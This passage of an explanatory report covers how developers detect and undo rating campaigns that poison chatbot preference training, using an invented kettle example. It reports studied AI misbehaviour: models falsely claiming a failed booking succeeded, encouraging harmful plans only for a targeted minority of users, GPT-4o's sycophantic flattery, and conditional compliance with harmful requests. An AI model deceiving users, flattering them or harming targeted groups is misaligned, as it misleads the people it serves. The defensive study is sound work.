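How well this works depends on how the developer forms the groups. Suppose the 400 honest kettle comparisons fall evenly into five groups, each split 64 to 16. If all 240 false comparisons land in one group, the median stays at 80%. If they spread evenly, every group is tied and the median falls to 50%, the same result as without grouping.

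An attacker who can choose groups does even better. A tie in one group takes 48 false comparisons, so ties in three groups take 144, fewer than the 240 needed when the developer adds up all comparisons. Groups should therefore depend on something hard to choose or fake, and the developer should keep the grouping secret. Assigning accounts at random would tend to spread a campaign across all groups.

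### Raters who exaggerate

Raters may also misreport their preferences to gain more influence over the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that developers should plan for this when they decide whom to ask, what incentives to offer and how to combine the answers.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by lying, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof. In an example adapted from the paper, Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. If both rate honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75, and Ana gets 0.5. If Ana pretends to dislike friendliness as strongly as Ben likes it, their preferences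 on friendliness cancel out and only detail counts. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and Ana gets 0.75.

A single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But methods that fully prevent this can also perform badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, the average satisfaction from any fully strategyproof method can fall to $1/k$ of the best achievable, or 20% with five raters. The proof uses a known theorem that any strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

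They avoid this result by adding an assumption, roughly that the chatbot can vary each feature of its answers independently. Their method fits a separate reward model to each rater, takes the median of each parameter, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour with the best worst case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

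where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each rater. The shortfall is measured against the behaviour with the highest average satisfaction. The factors $\kappa_i$ and $\kappa^*$ are larger when raters' comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. Four times as many comparisons from each rater would halve the possible gain from lying.

Chatbot users supply far too few ratings for these guarantees to be very useful. With 384 features and both $\kappa$ factors set to 1, bringing each part of the shortfall down to 0.1 would take 38,400 raters with about 57 trillion comparisons each. The method might do better in practice than its guarantee, but most users don't supply enough ratings to fit a separate reward model for each of them, so a developer would have to treat whole groups as single raters.

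The guarantee also holds only when one rater lies and the others' ratings stay fixed. Many accounts acting together can move the median, as in the five-group example.

In this theory, raters are honest if they report what they want the chatbot to do, so a rating campaign may not count as lying. A kettle maker who wants the chatbot to give the false answer can truthfully report that preference, and a strategyproof method would include it in the average it is designed to satisfy. The developer still needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as the kettle's manual, to reject the false answer.

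## Testing the retrained model and reversing damage

If false ratings get past the filters and the training method, the developer can find the damage by comparing the new model with the old one before release. If the developer misses the damage then, it can still restore the old model later, as long as it kept a copy.

### Comparing the new model with the old

General benchmarks are bad at detecting narrow changes. When Hillel and colleagues paired false answers directly with the plain question, the trained model gave the false answer more than nine times out of ten, but its TinyMMLU score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Most benchmarks have no question about the Arden kettle, and if one with 10,000 questions did, a wrong answer would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

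The developer therefore needs test questions about the topics that drew unusual bursts of ratings. A slow campaign produces no burst, so the test should also include questions whose answers somebody has a reason to manipulate. Both versions of the model should answer each question in several wordings, in new conversations with memory turned off, and without the claim that the campaign put in its prompts. Staff or software can then check the answers against a source such as the kettle's manual.

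The team needs many answers to each question to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the old model gives the false answer 20% of the time and the new one 30%. With 30 answers from each, the team would expect six false answers from the old model and nine from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200 answers from each, it would expect 40 and 60, and an unchanged model would show a rise that large less than 1% of the time. Testing 1,000 such questions on an unchanged model would still produce about seven false alarms, so the team should retest any suspicious question with more answers.

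Open-ended questions show what users will see, but multiple-choice questions may reveal the damage earlier. In the MIT study, invented facts showed up in multiple-choice answers with fewer poisoned ratings. The developer can also calculate the probability that each version of the model will produce a particular false sentence. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, a sample of 200 answers will almost certainly miss the change, but the calculation will show the hundredfold increase.

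Every update changes many answers for reasons unrelated to manipulation, so the team should also test similar products whose ratings looked normal. If the share of false answers rises by ten percentage points for the Arden kettle and nine for other kettles, a campaign against Arden probably isn't the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published a detailed account of an update that passed its tests but had to be withdrawn, although nobody had attacked the system. The company released the update, a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to quirks in the people who judge them instead of improving the answers.

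The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the thumbs signal alone, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

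The model had gone through several checks before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged |

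OpenAI had to weigh the favourable numbers against the testers' doubts. It released the model because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

After the release, staff monitored how people used the model and their feedback for two days. By Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

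This case shows that user ratings can help shift a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and that the shift can pass a test that relies on the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in an A/B test.

An A/B test is even less likely to catch a rating campaign. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns the Arden kettle, a test with 100,000 conversations would contain about one, and that user might not know the answer was false. Monitoring after release could also miss the false answer for months, because it would appear only in conversations about one kettle, whereas sycophancy affected conversations on almost any subject.

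OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, and hands-on testing gets more weight.
- Some models go through an extra "alpha" test with users who volunteer.
- The company announces small updates too and explains their known limitations.

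In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The promise to let behaviour problems block a release is the most useful one against rating campaigns, because it lets other evidence overrule the ratings. The alpha test could make manipulation worse if campaigners volunteered for it, so its ratings need the same checks as any others.

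### When only some users get the bad answer

A model can also treat most users well and a few badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, whose experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO, using thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking system failed. Users rated the model down when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

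In another setting, users talked about their problems as they might with a therapist. Some rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by details in their background information.

Two standard sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often showed little change, even when all the users in training rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% did, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Williams and colleagues then tried adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations. This stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it began talking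 users out of booking instead.

Averages hide this kind of change. If harmful answers rise from 0% to 80% for 2% of users, the average rises to only 1.6%. A random sample of 100 conversations then has a 20% chance of containing no harmful answers, and a tester who found one or two might dismiss them as flukes. The team should report results separately for each language, region and type of account, and look at the worst group as well as the average. It should also sample each group separately, because a random sample of all users would need 10,000 conversations to include 200 from a group that makes up 2% of users.

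The simulated users may not have behaved like real people. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) provides more recent evidence from OLMo 2, an openly released language model that its developers trained with DPO on 378,341 pairs of answers. The model almost always refused harmful requests, but complied 7.6% of the time when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Ordinary safety tests would miss this because they leave out such instructions.

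Nobody had planted the behaviour. GPT-4o had scored answers from 20 language models to create the pairs, and in some pairs the preferred answer complied with a harmful request while the rejected one refused. The pairs didn't come from users' ratings, but the finding shows that a flaw in ordinary preference data can produce a problem that appears only under certain conditions. A team testing the kettle question should therefore vary the wording around it, for example by asking for a short answer or putting the question at the end of a longer message.

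Xiao and Aranguri found the problem without knowing what to look for. They compared the old and new models' answers to a random sample of real users' prompts, then grouped the prompts by which training pairs seemed to push the answers in the same direction. People still had to read the groups and decide which were worrying. The method could reveal changes that no one thought to test for, but a random sample would rarely include a question about one kettle.

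### Responding to a suspected campaign

If tests or complaints point to a campaign, the team can take four steps.

1. Freeze the affected ratings, so that they can't enter another training run, reward model or test. Staff should keep them, because they need the evidence and may find that some ratings were honest.
2. Restore the last model and reward model from before the first suspicious rating. The version just before the current one may not be old enough.
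3. Retrain from that point without the suspect group and keep everything else the same.
4. Ask all the versions the same questions and compare their answers.

Restoring an old model also removes the update's improvements. If the only problem is one false answer about a kettle, the team may do better to add a temporary correction to the system prompt while it investigates. Insecure code would be harder to fix this way because it can appear in answers to many different requests.

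The following invented results illustrate how to read the comparison. The last row is a control to check whether having fewer ratings on the topic would alone have had the same effect.

| Model | False answers about the kettle |
|---|---|
| Earlier model | 20% |
| Released model | 60% |
| Retrained without the 240 suspect ratings | 22% |
| Retrained without 240 kettle ratings chosen at random | 58% |

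These results would be strong evidence that the suspect ratings caused most of the change. They wouldn't prove dishonesty, because ratings from honest owners of a redesigned kettle could produce the same results. The team would still have to check the manual. If the third row had stayed near 60%, it would mean that the team had missed part of the campaign or that something else had caused the change.

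Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining brings the problem back if unidentified poisoned data remain. How much this matters depends on how many honest ratings the topic has. Suppose the team finds 192 of the 240 false ratings. If the topic has 400 honest ratings, the false answer's share falls to 29%, but if it has only 20, the 48 missed ratings still give the false answer 76%. On a topic with so few honest ratings, the team should remove every rating from the affected period, since few honest ones would be lost.

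All this depends on records that the developer must have kept from the start:

- every rating, with its prompt, answers and time, a pseudonymous account code, and the model version that wrote the answers
- a list of the ratings used in each training run, with their weights and what the filters removed
- copies of the model and reward model from before each round of preference training
- the training code, settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix the order of the data and other chance choices)
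- the test questions and each version's answers
- the testers' warnings and the name of whoever approved the release

Keeping account codes conflicts with privacy. If the developer deletes them after 30 days and discovers the campaign on day 60, it has to guess which ratings came from the group before removing them. One compromise is to store the codes separately, restrict who can use them, and delete them once no model trained on those ratings is still in use. The developer should also practise restoring an old version, because even a planned switch can take a day.

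### Tracing the change to particular ratings

Sometimes the team finds a false answer but has no suspect group. Data attribution methods try to identify the training examples that caused a behaviour. One definition of an example's influence, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier research, compares training with and without it:

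$$\text{influence of example } i = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{trained on } D) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{trained on } D \text{ without } i)$$

where $D$ is the whole training set. A campaign can be hard to find this way. If 240 ratings all teach the same falsehood, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may have an influence near zero even though together they caused the whole change. The team would have to measure the influence of groups.

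Retraining for every example would also cost far too much. Xiao and Aranguri use a cheaper method based on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They run a pair's preferred and rejected answers through the old model and subtract the average activations for one from those for the other. The result is a list of numbers, $v_d$, that represents the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They do the same with the new and old models' answers to test questions, which gives the direction of the change, $v_c$. The score for each pair is the cosine similarity of the two:

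$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_c \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_c \rVert\,\lVert v_d \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. The researchers then changed the training data and retrained OLMo 2 to see whether it gave harmful answers less often.

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
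| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 2.9% |
| Reverse the choices in those 30,000 pairs | 1.7% |
| Remove everything from four source models that a variant of the score singled out | 1.2% |

Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair. Reversing choices lowered the model's score on a math test from 72.5% to 68.2%, and reversing random choices did about as much damage, so removal is safer.

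The most useful result for dealing with a rating campaign is that removing whole sources worked better than removing pairs one at a time, because a group of linked accounts is a similar kind of source. But 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset, and the kettle campaign has only 240 false ratings. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, harmful answers fell to 5.1% with their method and below 4% with both of the methods that need more computation. The study doesn't show that any method could pick out a few hundred pairs.

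Attribution also can't distinguish lies from mistakes. The 80 honest raters who wrongly chose the false kettle answer pushed the model in the same direction as the campaign, so their ratings would get similar scores. The method can give staff a shorter list to investigate, but they still have to retrain the model to confirm the cause. Outsiders usually can't do even this much. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because no other recent, competitive open model comes with both its preference data and its earlier versions.

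### Whether unlearning can replace retraining

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model to remove the effect of some of its training data, using less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. None matched retraining across the different attacks.

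The simplest method is to continue training the model on the clean data. This worked fairly well against an attack that lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy, raising accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, which are more like a rating campaign. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model in directions that training on clean data hardly affects, and found some support for this in simple linear models. The only language model they tested was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current chatbots. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied a lot between attacks on image models.

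A real team would probably know only some of the false ratings. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" to mean removing the effect of known examples, and "unlearning" to mean removing a whole behaviour using some examples of it. They cite experiments in which methods designed for untraining failed badly at unlearning. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

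Retraining has the same weakness, because the unidentified data stay in the training set. A method that could generalise from the known examples might do better. Schoepf and Foster developed such a method for poisoned data with hidden triggers. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. A false answer to an ordinary question may be harder to remove cleanly, because a method that generalises too far could also damage true answers about other kettles.

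Unlearning can also hide a falsehood without removing it. Triantafillou and colleagues describe research in which models stopped producing the exact text they were supposed to forget but still expressed the same content in other words. The kettle model might stop saying that the kettle "switches itself off" but start saying that it "shuts down automatically". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites a study in which removed information came back after further training on harmless, unrelated data. Chatbots get further training regularly, so the team would have to repeat its tests after every update.

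The main argument for unlearning is that it costs less than retraining, but this argument is weaker for ratings than for most training data. Ratings usually enter late in training, so the developer can retrain from a copy saved just before that stage instead of starting from scratch. Xiao and Aranguri retrained a 7-billion-parameter model this way dozens of times for one study.

Frequent updates make retraining harder. For a product that updates as often as Cursor's, undoing a campaign that began a month ago could mean repeating well over 100 rounds of training. Much of the later feedback would also be about answers from manipulated versions, which a clean version might never give. Unlearning could be worth trying as a temporary repair while the developer retrains from an older copy, if the repaired model passes the same open-ended tests.
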